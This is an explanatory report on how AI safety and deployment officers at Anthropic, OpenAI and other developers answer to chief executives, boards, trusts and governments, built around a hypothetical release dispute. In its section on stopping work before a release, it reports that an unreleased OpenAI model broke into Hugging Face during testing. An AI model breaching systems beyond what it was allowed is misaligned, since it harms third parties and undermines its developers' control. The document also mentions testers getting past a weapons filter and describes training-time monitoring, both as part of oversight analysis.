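# How AI safety and deployment officers answer to boards, owners and governments

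## What accountability means for an AI safety officer

AI companies and government agencies appoint people to judge whether an AI system is safe enough to build or release. These people have different titles but are all called safety officers here. A company risk officer oversees risks across the whole business. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) proposes that this officer report to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. A head of preparedness, a title used at OpenAI, leads the staff who test new models for dangerous abilities. A deployment review board is a panel that reviews planned releases one at a time and approves each one, sends it back or makes a recommendation to its superiors. An agency chief AI officer oversees how a government department uses AI, including systems the department buys from companies.

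In a hypothetical case, a company plans to release a model on Monday. On Thursday its safety officer objects in writing because testers have found a way around the filter that keeps the model from helping with weapons work, and a repair needs two more weeks. The chief executive has read the objection and wants to proceed. The company now has to establish who may decide, who else must hear of the dispute before Monday, who will judge the decision afterwards, and what can happen to the officer and the chief executive. If nobody settled these points in advance, the highest-ranking person in the room on Thursday will probably settle them.

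### Actor, forum, consequences

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) gives a definition widely used in and beyond the study of public administration. It describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens had European Union officials in mind, but the definition applies easily to other settings. The actor can be a person or an organisation, and the forum can be a superior, a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist.

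In the Thursday case, the chief executive might be the actor and the board the forum. The chief executive would give the board the test results and the reasons for going ahead. Directors would then ask how long the testers needed to get past the filter and what a two-week delay would cost. Finally, the board would approve or condemn the decision.

Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include its last element, consequences. Some hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens argues that the forum must be able to impose a sanction, even if it never does, because otherwise the actor is only volunteering information. He prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because a forum may reward good conduct, and because an ombudsman who cannot punish anyone may still win redress for a citizen. He also counts a veto as a consequence, so a board that can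 hold back a release can impose a consequence before any harm occurs.

*LAAF* (2026), a later framework for applications built on large language models, adds standards to the list. Accountability then needs an actor, a forum, standards, a process for explanation and implications, and fails if any one is missing. A board with no agreed standard for the filter can judge the release only by its results or by how confident the chief executive sounded. *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) addresses timing, contrasting Bovens, who expects the actor to update the forum regularly, with the political scientist Staffan Lindberg, who suggests that the principal can demand an account at any time. A safety officer who reports to the board every quarter meets the duty to update regularly, but the directors may still not learn of Thursday's objection until long after Monday.

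Accountability in this sense mostly looks backward, but Bovens allows for exceptions. A parliamentary committee may make ministers defend their positions before they leave for a meeting in Brussels, and may force them to change those positions. He gives Denmark's committee on European affairs as an active example. A similar hearing before a model is released is more suitable than a review months later, at least where the company cannot easily withdraw the model.

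### Responsibility, authority and transparency

Responsibility means having the task. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI*, a 2024 overview of the field, ties responsibility to explicit obligations defined in advance, and accountability to reporting one's conduct to an authority and justifying it. Authority means having the right to decide. On Thursday the officer has the task of checking the filter, while the right to set the release date may belong to the chief executive alone. That split can work if everyone knows about it, but it becomes unfair when an officer who had no power to stop a release is later blamed for it. It can also be unclear who has the task. Schuett asks whether responsibility for managing AI risk falls to researchers and engineers, the legal and compliance department or a governance team, and finds that companies do not always have an answer.

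Bovens treats transparency as only a precondition for accountability, because publishing information does not commit any particular forum to examine it. For example, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay on 30 November 2026 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. The essay made the decision and its reason public, but reading it gave nobody the right to call for the evidence or reverse the decision. Any accountability for the pause has to come from people who hold those rights.

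The same distinction between transparency and accountability applies to company policies. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, Anthropic sets itself safety goals and undertakes to "openly grade our progress" against them. Because the company grades itself, this is transparency, and it becomes accountability only when another body can dispute the grade and act on it. A voluntary policy can still meet that standard, since Bovens accepts obligations that an actor takes on by choice, such as a voluntary audit. Anthropic also aims to have independent outsiders review its Risk Reports, the published assessments in which it explains whether a model's benefits justify its risks. Such a review comes closer to accountability in Bovens's sense, depending on what the reviewers may ask and what consequences their verdict can have.

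Bovens counts accountability as one form of control, alongside orders, budgets and financial incentives. A chief executive who orders the officer to withdraw an objection, for example, exercises control without anyone having to explain anything.

### What the officer knows and the principal does not

A safety officer acts on behalf of somebody else. Economists call the party that delegates a task the "principal" and the party that carries it out the "agent". In *Theory of the Firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) defined the relationship as a contract under which one or more principals engage an agent to perform a service and give the agent some power to make decisions. They argued that if both sides pursue their own interests, there is good reason to expect that the agent will not always do what is best for the principal.

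The difficulty has two sources. The officer knows more than the principal, having read the test transcripts and spoken to the testers, while a director may have seen only a two-page summary. The officer's interests also differ from the principal's. An officer may be too cautious, because the officer would be blamed for an accident while somebody else would be credited with the revenue from a successful launch. But an officer who owns shares in the company, or who has to work with the product team next week, has reasons to call the hole in the filter minor. Nobody can tell from the job title which incentive is stronger. In October 2024 Anthropic made Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who carries out its scaling policy, so one man held both a safety post and a senior executive post.

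Jensen and Meckling broke the cost of the problem into parts:

agency costs = monitoring costs + bonding costs + residual loss

Monitoring is what the principal spends to watch and steer the agent, for instance when a board hires its own experts to repeat the filter test. Bonding is what the agent spends to give the principal some assurance, as when the officer commits in advance to a published test and gives up the freedom to improvise. Residual loss is the damage from the bad decisions that still get through. For a safety officer, these include approving a dangerous release that the board would have stopped and needlessly delaying a harmless one. Since monitoring and bonding take money and time, a board will generally do best to tolerate some residual loss. Catastrophic harm is difficult to count this way, because the "dollar equivalent" in which Jensen and Meckling measured the loss is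 hard to work out for a weapon that a model helped to build.

They also observed that the problem exists at every level of management. The officer on Thursday is in the middle of the chain, and knows more than the board but less than the engineers who built the filter. Schuett passes on a warning from earlier research on risk management that staff who check the work of others may not realise they see only what those others choose to show them.

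A board may rely on the safety officer to learn what the chief executive is doing. If the chief executive sets the officer's pay and can end the appointment, the board's source of information depends on the person the board wants to monitor. An officer whom the chief executive tells to drop an objection must then weigh a superior who can quickly cut their pay or dismiss them against directors who may never hear of the matter.

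### More than one principal

The chief executive wants a release on Monday. The directors also want revenue, but they could lose the company in a disaster. Investors may care about a rival's launch date. Some companies add bodies with their own safety mission, such as the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The role of governments varies more. A government is the principal of its own agency's chief AI officer, but a court that hears a case against an AI company is a forum and not anyone's principal.

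An officer who answers to several forums faces what Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. The forums want different information and apply different criteria, so they are likely to judge the same conduct differently. A safety committee could thank the officer for a two-week delay that investors complain about. Answering to several forums could also give the officer more freedom to act, since an agent with several masters can often find one who approves.

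Having several principals can weaken oversight even when they all want the same thing. Gailmard's *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making* (2009) shows this with a mathematical model of two legislative committees that oversee one agency. The agency carries out a project at cost D = θ − ξ, where θ is the job's inherent cost and ξ is the agency's effort to reduce it. The committees see D, but they can't tell whether a high cost reflects a hard job or low effort. Either committee can pay for an audit, which reveals θ with probability π, and both committees then learn the result.

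For example, suppose an audit costs 6 and succeeds half the time, and the truth is worth 10 to each of two committees. A committee that pays for the audit alone expects to gain only 5, so neither orders it, even though together they would expect to gain 10. Better audits do not necessarily help. If one committee has already paid for an audit that succeeds nine times in ten, a second independent audit raises the chance of learning the truth only from 90 to 99 per cent, so the other committee has little reason to pay for one.

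Gailmard does not claim that this always happens. At some audit costs the committees check as much as they jointly should, and a committee may want the publicity from its own investigation. The model also assumes that every finding leaks to all the overseers, which fits Congress better than an AI company, where a confidential test report may never reach the investors or a regulator. Still, a board and outside evaluators who count on each other could leave the filter unexamined without disagreeing. Critics of layered risk management in banks and other firms have made the same complaint less formally, and Schuett quotes one version: "when there are several people in charge—no one really is".

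### Four questions for any arrangement

An arrangement for holding a safety officer to account can fail at any of four points, so the questions are what powers the officer has, what information reaches the people overseeing the officer, how they judge the officer's conduct, and what consequences follow.

A description of the officer's mandate has to cover both the task and the right to decide. In the Thursday case, it would include whether the officer can stop the release, delay it or only advise against it, and whether the chief executive must answer the officer's objection before overriding it.

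The route by which information reaches the principal matters as much as its content, because a warning passed to the board through the chief executive may be much softer by the time the board hears it. Since April 2026 Anthropic has had to give regular briefings to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that can appoint a majority of the company's directors. Whether such a body would learn of a new dispute within a few days depends on what else the rules require.

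If the chief executive both decides on the release and reviews that decision, no separate forum exists. A separate forum may still struggle to find the right person to question, since engineers, testers, the officer and the chief executive all had a part in the result. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands and describes several ways to deal with it. A forum can hold the whole organisation liable, make the person at the top answer for everyone, hold any member answerable for the group, or judge each person by their own contribution. He finds the last the most morally adequate. The officer's written objection also counts for most under that approach, whereas it changes little for the officer if the company as a whole is fined.

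Both the officer and the chief executive should face consequences for their decisions, after good outcomes as well as bad ones. Suppose the officer warns that a filter is weak, the company releases the model on Monday anyway, and nothing goes wrong. A board that sees only the outcome may conclude that the chief executive was bold and the officer raised a false alarm, even though the filter was as weak as the officer said. The officer then has a reason to keep quiet next time. Stronger consequences would make this worse, so a forum that can reward and punish needs enough information to judge the decision separately from how it turned out.

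Formal accountability means answering to a principal under written rules that set who reports what, who judges it and what consequences can follow. Informal accountability means answering to others through personal ties, reputation, shared norms and unwritten expectations. One relationship can contain both. In Bovens's example, a minister has to account to parliament, but parliament relies on unwritten rules if it then calls for the minister's resignation.

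## The officer's mandate: advising, approving and stopping a release

A safety officer can have three powers over a release. An officer who advises gives an opinion, and somebody else decides. An officer who approves jointly must agree, along with at least one other person, before the release can go ahead. An officer with the power to stop a release can halt it alone, whether or not anyone has asked for an opinion, and the halt lasts until somebody authorized to lift it does so.

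Joint approval and a power to stop both let one person block a release, but they differ in what happens when the officer does nothing. Suppose the officer in the Thursday case falls ill over the weekend. A release that needs the officer's approval has to wait, but if the officer only has a power to stop, the model goes out on Monday. But joint approval works only when somebody brings the decision to the officer, while an officer with a power to stop can also halt a training run that nobody submitted.

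The officer's influence depends on more than whether the role is called adviser or co-approver. An adviser whom the chief executive must answer in writing, with a copy to the board, may achieve more than a co-approver whom the chief executive can replace at short notice.

On paper, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) and chief executive jointly approve releases, while OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of staff, mostly advises on them. Most other large developers describe no comparable officer in their safety frameworks.

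### Anthropic: approval by two people

Version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 8 July 2026. In it, Anthropic attaches its main approval procedure to the periodic Risk Report, and not to each release. The procedure has four steps:

1. Anthropic's own subject experts assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Other staff criticise the draft, looking for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and claims that need more evidence. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too.
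3. The chief executive and the RSO receive the report together with the criticism. They decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what happens to any development or release plans that depend on it.
4. After approving the report, they promptly send their decision, the report and the staff's criticism to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT).

Because the criticism accompanies the report, a director can see which objections the chief executive and the RSO were given. But the directors and trustees see the report and criticism after the decision, and they ordinarily have no vote on it.

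Both bodies must explicitly approve the Risk Report if a comparison with competitors' risks plays "a major role" in the decision to proceed. Anthropic calls such a comparison a marginal risk analysis, meaning an argument that its systems add relatively little to the danger that other companies' systems already pose. For example, the chief executive might argue that two rivals already sell models that help just as much with weapons work. That argument could justify almost any release if the rest of the industry is careless enough, which is a good reason not to leave the decision to the two people who want to use it.

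It is less clear who decides that the exception applies. When Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high and relies even partly on the comparison, it has to publish more about its competitors. It needs the approval of the board and the trust only when the comparison plays a major role, and the policy does not define "major". Interpreting the policy is one of the RSO's duties, so the two people who would otherwise make the final decision also seem to decide whether the board and the trust must approve it. A director who reads the report later could object that the decision should have come to the board first, but the model may be in use by then.

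The policy also has no rule for a disagreement between the chief executive and the RSO. They make the "ultimate determination" together, which most naturally means that both must agree and that the RSO can block a plan. However, Anthropic sets out no procedure for taking such a dispute to the board, and the policy does not specify who appoints the RSO, for how long, or who can remove them. If the chief executive can replace the RSO at will, they could overcome an objection by appointing someone who agrees with them.

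An RSO who wants to refuse approval also has fewer fixed rules to cite now. Until February 2026 Anthropic had committed itself not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, so inadequate safeguards were reason enough to refuse. The current policy has no such general rule. Anthropic still promises to delay in certain situations involving highly capable models, for instance when it clearly leads every competitor and cannot yet make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. Except in those situations, or where one of a few standing promises about safeguards applies, the RSO will usually have to persuade the chief executive that the costs outweigh the benefits.

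### Six duties in one post

Anthropic lists six duties for the RSO and adds that there may be others:

- proposing changes to the policy when needed
- approving relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, on the basis of the company's risk assessments
- checking major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, against the policy
- overseeing how the company carries out the policy, including whether the work has enough resources
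- receiving and dealing with reports of possible breaches
- making judgement calls about what the policy means and how it applies.

The duty to check contracts may matter more than it seems. If the company has promised a partner the model by Monday, a two-week delay becomes expensive. An RSO who saw the contract before it was signed could have insisted on a clause allowing a delay.

The other duties conflict because one person helps write the rules, applies them to particular models, interprets them and hears complaints about violations. For example, Anthropic promises to keep its filters against chemical and biological weapons work at least as robust as an earlier set, its first "Constitutional Classifiers". Suppose the RSO decides that a filter with a known hole still meets that standard because a repair is two weeks away, and approves the release. An engineer who thinks the release breaks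 the policy would then be complaining to the RSO about the RSO's own interpretation.

Anthropic places some checks on its Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). The board must approve changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), and the recipients of any complaint about the RSO's conduct must include at least one director. But nobody has to confirm the RSO's interpretations of the policy. About once a year, Anthropic commissions outside reviewers to check whether it followed its main procedures, not whether the outcomes were good. They would probably find nothing wrong with a generous interpretation, because the RSO is entitled to make it.

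Combining the duties still has advantages. It eases the problem of many hands, because the board knows whom to question. Someone who approves releases also learns where the policy is vague or out of date, and a say over resources helps the RSO get tests done before the meeting where the release is decided. These are good arguments for letting the RSO approve releases and propose changes to the policy, since the board still votes on the changes. The case is weaker for letting the person who approves releases also interpret the policy, because a lenient interpretation can make a breach count as compliance before anyone has grounds to complain.

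Anthropic describes the RSO only as "a designated member of staff", without naming the person. Its directors and employees presumably know who it is, but outsiders cannot tell from version 3.4 whether Jared Kaplan still holds the post. They therefore don't know whether the second approval on a Risk Report comes from a co-founder or from someone with much less standing to refuse.

### The Thursday objection at Anthropic

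If the dispute over the filter happened at Anthropic, the release might not go through the four steps at all. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months and does not tie them to releases, so Monday would probably fall between two of them. If the new model is significantly more capable than those whose risks Anthropic has already analysed publicly, the company must publish an analysis of it on release, but the policy contains no separate procedure for approving that analysis.

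The RSO must still approve "relevant" deployment decisions. If the RSO objects, the release lacks one of its two approvals, and no written procedure lets the chief executive proceed without it. An objection from a more junior officer is only advice, so the chief executive and the RSO can release the model despite it.

The officer's best argument would be the promise about filters. The dispute would then be whether this filter, with the hole the testers found, is still as robust as the original classifiers. Testers can at least partly answer that by attacking both. It would be a much better question for the officer than whether the benefits of a Monday release outweigh the risks.

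The board might not hear about the dispute for some time. Anthropic has to track and report noteworthy departures from the safeguards described in an earlier Risk Report, but it generally reports them in a later one, which could be months away. A formal complaint about a breach could reach the directors sooner if Anthropic substantiated it and found a material safety risk, but neither process requires anyone to tell them before Monday.

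### OpenAI: advice to the chief executive

The current version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) appears to be the second, dated 15 April 2025. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it "will evolve" the framework, which Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported as a rewrite. Two weeks later, OpenAI rated its new model, Astra, under the framework in *Path to Astra*, which still linked to the April 2025 version. OpenAI does not seem to have published a replacement by mid-November 2026.

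OpenAI has added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), to satisfy laws in California and the European Union. It assigns legal compliance to two OpenAI companies, one American and one Irish. It refers readers to the older framework to learn who decides on a release.

Under that framework, the process starts with automated tests of a model's dangerous abilities, and staff summarise the results in a Capabilities Report. The SAG reads the report and decides whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, has not, or needs deeper study. A model that significantly increases existing routes to severe harm reaches the level OpenAI calls High and needs adequate safeguards before release. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Safeguards Report then lists the ways that harm could happen,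 the protections against each and how well they work.

The SAG can recommend the release, ask for more tests, or find the protections insufficient and propose other conditions. Its recommendation goes to OpenAI's leadership, which the framework defines as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership makes the final decision and may accept whatever risk remains. The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees these decisions.

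The SAG makes the final decision on a few matters. It approves the threat models, which describe how a given ability could lead to disaster, and it decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. It can only make recommendations about the release itself. OpenAI writes that leadership can decide without the SAG's participation, so that the group cannot "filibuster".

That rule reasonably aims to stop the SAG from gaining an unauthorized veto by never finishing its review, and it gives the board one final decision-maker to hold responsible. But OpenAI could have prevented such delays with a deadline, for example by requiring the SAG to report within five days. Letting leadership proceed without the group also allows a chief executive who expects a negative recommendation to avoid receiving one.

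The SAG also depends on the people it advises, because leadership appoints its members and chair and can renew the members' one-year terms. The chair makes any final decisions the group needs, so a chief executive who wanted a more agreeable SAG would have to replace only the chair. OpenAI also asks the group to make its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still mitigating the risk. Most advisers would try to do that anyway, but a written instruction makes it somewhat harder for them to recommend simply delaying a release.

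Senior staff below the chief executive run OpenAI's safety work. Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails* names two of them, Saachi Jain and Amelia Glaese, who is a vice president. Under the framework, the leader of the safety organisation oversees implementation with the SAG but has no separate right to approve or refuse a release.

If the Thursday objection arose at OpenAI, the Safeguards Report should describe the hole in the filter. If the SAG had already recommended the release, OpenAI would have to check the new evidence and review whether the safeguards were still sufficient. The SAG might then propose a compromise, such as releasing the model on Monday to a small group of trusted customers and to everyone else after the repair. Leadership could accept that, or reject it and release the model to everyone.

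The officer could cite OpenAI's commitment not to deploy a model at the High level until its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. But the chief executive, who wants to release on Monday, also makes the final decision on whether the safeguards meet that standard. OpenAI documents the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary, so the chief executive could not easily deny later that there was an objection. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand the same record, although no rule in the framework requires anyone to send it the objection before Monday.

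The main difference between the two companies is that Anthropic's chief executive needs the Responsible Scaling Officer's agreement, at least where the approval rules apply, while OpenAI's chief executive does not need the Safety Advisory Group's. This difference matters less if Anthropic's chief executive can freely choose and remove the officer.

### Stopping work before a release

A model can do harm before anyone proposes to release it. During testing in July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Constantin reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what it could do. An officer who reviews only planned releases would have had no occasion to look at the model.

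OpenAI's framework does contain a rule for stopping work before the release stage. At the Critical level, which is above High, a model could create a new way of causing severe harm. OpenAI commits to halting further development of such a model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. With this rule, a safety officer does not have to argue for each pause separately, but somebody still has to declare that the model has reached the threshold.

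In April 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, but Astra reached that level before the update. On 7 August 2026 the company determined that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, and on 1 September it concluded that the model met the threshold. Between those dates, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It had also put its largest planned training run on hold, and Business Standard reports that this run restarted on 28 August. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety concerns.

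The halt was partial. On 18 August some training and evaluation of Astra met the company's new security requirements, while many other jobs remained paused. This satisfied the framework if the new requirements amounted to a Critical standard, which OpenAI judged for itself. Its announcement attributes every decision to "we" and does not mention the SAG. The episode is good evidence that OpenAI will stop work even when that means a considerable sacrifice, but it is hardly any evidence that its safety staff could have forced it to stop.

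A smaller change from the same month comes closer to giving staff the power to stop an activity. OpenAI now runs automated monitoring on its more capable models when they use tools during training and evaluation. If the system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

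Under the rule for alarms, doubt leads to a pause, so nobody has to persuade the chief executive first. But in the release procedure, an unresolved objection leaves the decision with leadership. If OpenAI applied the alarm rule to the Thursday case, it would not release the model on Monday unless somebody showed that the hole in the filter was harmless. A company will be more reluctant to give staff the same power over releases, though, because a false alarm there might cost weeks of revenue, while one during training wastes some hours of computing.

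By November OpenAI had also extended its reviews to earlier stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from research in isolated test environments to use by the company's employees, and another before release to outsiders. This would help with cases like the Hugging Face break-in, although OpenAI writes only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG. Under the 2025 framework, the SAG reviews every deployment the framework covers. OpenAI may want to spare the group hundreds of routine decisions, but then somebody has to decide which ones are routine.

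### What other companies put in writing

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compared the safety frameworks that twelve companies had published after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. The research came from SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management. The researchers wrote 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored every framework on each from 0 to 100 per cent. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher first scored the governance criteria, and two others checked all the scores for consistency. The team published the quotations and reasoning behind each score.

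The median score for risk governance was 20 per cent, with Cohere lowest at 7 and Anthropic highest at 49. A company that copied the best provision on every governance criterion would have scored 75. Taken together, the companies' frameworks therefore already contained much of what the researchers looked for. The gap between the median company and this combined best was wider for governance than for any other area.

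Eight of the twelve companies scored zero on the criterion of having an executive risk officer. Anthropic scored 75 per cent for the RSO, though Stelling and colleagues found it unclear whether the RSO makes decisions or advises and challenges those who do. Under version 3.4, the RSO does some of both. Microsoft scored 25 per cent because it has a Chief Responsible AI Officer but does not clearly define that officer's duties. G42 and Cohere also scored 25 per cent, for partly similar roles.

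The table compares Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI with Anthropic and OpenAI, using the descriptions and scores that Stelling and colleagues gave the companies' frameworks as they stood in 2025. The column on release decisions covers whether a framework explains how the company decides whether to proceed.

| Company | Who judges the risk | Executive risk officer | Release decisions | Risk governance overall |
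|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | RSO | 75% | 75% | 49% |
| OpenAI | SAG advises leadership | 0% | 75% | 35% |
| Microsoft | Designated senior executives, and a Chief Responsible AI Officer with unclear duties | 25% | 75% | 25% |
| xAI | Some sign of assigned responsibility, few details | 0% | 10% | 16% |
| Meta | A leadership team | 0% | 75% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | No executive risk officer described | 0% | At least 50% | 12% |

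Of the four companies added here, Microsoft seems closest to giving specific people the power to approve a release, since it delegates authority over risk to executives of specified ranks. Those executives may also be responsible for releasing products. Meta's leadership team decides, and the company commits to stopping development if its safeguards fail, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a threat. That condition might not be met if a rival's model already made the same attack possible. xAI writes that it "may" temporarily shut down a system, which gives a safety officer very little basis for insisting on a shutdown. Google DeepMind's scores do not show who, if anyone, has the power to advise on, approve or stop a release. For most of the twelve companies, the researchers found it unclear who had the final decision or a veto.

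A zero on one criterion can be misleading because OpenAI and Anthropic chose different designs, and the scoring rates each design separately. OpenAI scored zero for an executive risk officer but 90 per cent for its advisory committee, the SAG, while Anthropic scored only 10 per cent for an advisory committee. The scores do not show whether an officer who must agree is better than a committee that the chief executive can ignore, though the officer looks better in the Thursday case.

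The researchers acknowledge other limits. They scored whether a framework contains a commitment, not whether the commitment is good or the company keeps it. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually describe a model and its test results, although it had committed to sharing such results. A company with strong practices but a thin document would score too low. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came second for governance with 38 per cent. Some of the scores are already old, since Anthropic has issued five new versions of its policy after the one that earned the RSO 75 per cent.

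No framework records how an officer's powers have worked in practice, which is the most serious gap for judging the officer's mandate. A company whose officer has refused three releases could get the same score as one whose chief executive has never asked the officer's opinion.

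## Boards, trusts and owners as the officer's superiors

When a chief executive overrules a safety officer, only someone above the chief executive can reverse the decision before the release. In most companies this is the board of directors, which can replace the chief executive. At OpenAI the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can also intervene, and at Anthropic the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) can put pressure on the board.

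### What a board needs

The directors need the officer's memo, or the chance to telephone the officer, to check the chief executive's account of the Thursday objection. They need enough expertise to ask a useful question, such as whether an ordinary user could find the same way around the filter. They also need time, because outside directors usually have other jobs, and one who receives two hundred pages of test results on Friday evening will not get through much of it by Monday.

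The board's power over the officer's career matters as much as its access to information. If the directors must agree to the officer's appointment, pay and dismissal, the officer can safely be blunt with them. A second reporting line to the board, like the one Schuett proposes, gets information to the directors but does not by itself stop a chief executive from punishing the officer for using that line.

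### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board formed the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) on 28 May 2024. According to OpenAI (2024), four directors led it: Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, the chief executive. Five senior employees also joined, including the heads of preparedness, safety systems, alignment science and security. The committee's first task was a 90-day review of the company's safeguards. It could only make recommendations to the full board.

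This committee had plenty of expertise because its members included the people who ran the safety work. But a head of preparedness who thought a model was unsafe would have had to contradict Altman in front of the directors. Altman was also helping to judge safeguards he was responsible for.

After the review, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the SSC would become an independent board committee chaired by Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general. Altman left the committee, and none of the listed members were employees. The committee also gained authority, along with the full board, to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

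Removing the chief executive and his staff made the committee more independent, but it also took away the members who knew the tests firsthand. OpenAI's leadership would now brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases. The company said the committee would also have "regular engagement" with representatives of the safety and security teams. It did not explain who would choose the representatives, whether a senior executive would attend, or whether a worried employee could ask for a meeting.

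### The October 2025 memorandum

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, under the control of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. California's attorney general agreed not to object, on conditions that the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out. Several of them concern the SSC:

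- The SSC belongs to the foundation's board, not the company's.
- On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not the financial interests of shareholders.
- A contract between the foundation and the company gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions.
- The SSC can require measures to reduce a risk, up to halting a release, even when the model meets the company's own risk thresholds.
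- The SSC's chair may not be a director of the company but can attend all meetings of its board and committees.
- The foundation must notify the attorney general before it materially changes the SSC's authority.

Delaware's attorney general obtained similar commitments. According to State AG Report, these include that only the foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors, and that the company must put safety and security above shareholders' interests.

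The power to halt a release that meets the thresholds would be valuable in the Thursday case. The chief executive might argue, perhaps correctly, that the filter passes the test in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The SSC could still hold the model for two weeks because its members think the test is too easy. If the SSC lacked this power, the company could limit the committee's judgement by writing lenient thresholds.

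The rule about the mission would also bar a director from defending a Monday release by citing the revenue OpenAI would lose by waiting. But the mission, to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, is broad enough to support many arguments for speed. A chief executive could claim that a delay keeps a useful medical tool from patients or helps a less careful rival.

Kolter, the chair, has a right to everything that the company regularly shares with its own directors, plus anything extra they receive about AI safety. That right doesn't cover a test report that the directors never receive.

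The memorandum also contains no rule on who appoints, pays or dismisses safety staff. The foundation's board appoints the company's directors, who oversee the chief executive, and OpenAI's leadership appoints the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). The SSC could halt a release because of an officer's warning and then have no say if the chief executive later dismissed that officer. Its right to approve safety actions might cover such a dismissal, but that depends on a contract OpenAI has not published.

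### Who has the final say on a release

According to press accounts, the SSC can halt new AI systems it finds unsafe (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*) and holds veto rights over safety decisions (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*). But the Preparedness Framework leaves the final decision to the chief executive or a designate. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, reports both powers and notes that having a legal right to intervene is different from using it.

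OpenAI's documents are consistent if the two powers operate at different levels. In an update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) said that the SAG makes recommendations to leadership, while the SSC oversees major releases and can delay one. The framework published two months later kept that division, and the October memorandum spelled out the committee's power to halt. So leadership decides whether to release a model, and the SSC can stop a release that leadership has approved.

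It is harder to tell whether leadership must wait for the committee. An "approval right" suggests that a release needs the SSC's agreement, while a power to halt suggests that the release goes ahead unless the SSC stops it. The difference matters if the officer's objection reaches the committee on Saturday and its members cannot meet until Tuesday. The contract should settle the question, and the board's September 2024 resolution defining the committee's authority might too, but neither has been published.

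Kolter's testimony at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI suggests that the SSC looks at important models before release. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that criticised the company's restructuring, quotes him as saying that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. On many other occasions, its requests for information or data before a "final review" had held up a model. He also testified that the committee met no pushback.

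That is good evidence that the SSC uses its power. It is weaker evidence of what would happen if Altman strongly opposed a delay, because Kolter did not give the models, the dates or the reasons. In 2025, Kolter had declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted a release, because its proceedings were confidential. The public learned of the two requests only because of a lawsuit.

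### Directors on both boards

Kolter sat only on the foundation's board when OpenAI restructured, but the other three members of the SSC were also directors of the company. One of them might discuss a launch's importance for sales at a company meeting and judge the same launch for the foundation two days later. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for such directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

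The overlap is somewhat useful because directors who attend company meetings know what the company plans. Kolter's right to attend gives him much of that knowledge without making him responsible for the business, which seems better than having him sit on both boards. The memorandum requires directors who do sit on both to take annual training on their duty to the mission. The company's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training.

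Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, argued more broadly to Gioino that Altman had selected the current board, and that although its members probably won't do anything extreme soon, OpenAI needs rules that will work for decades, even with less congenial successors. He also thinks a foundation board with few constraints could harm investors and its own cause.

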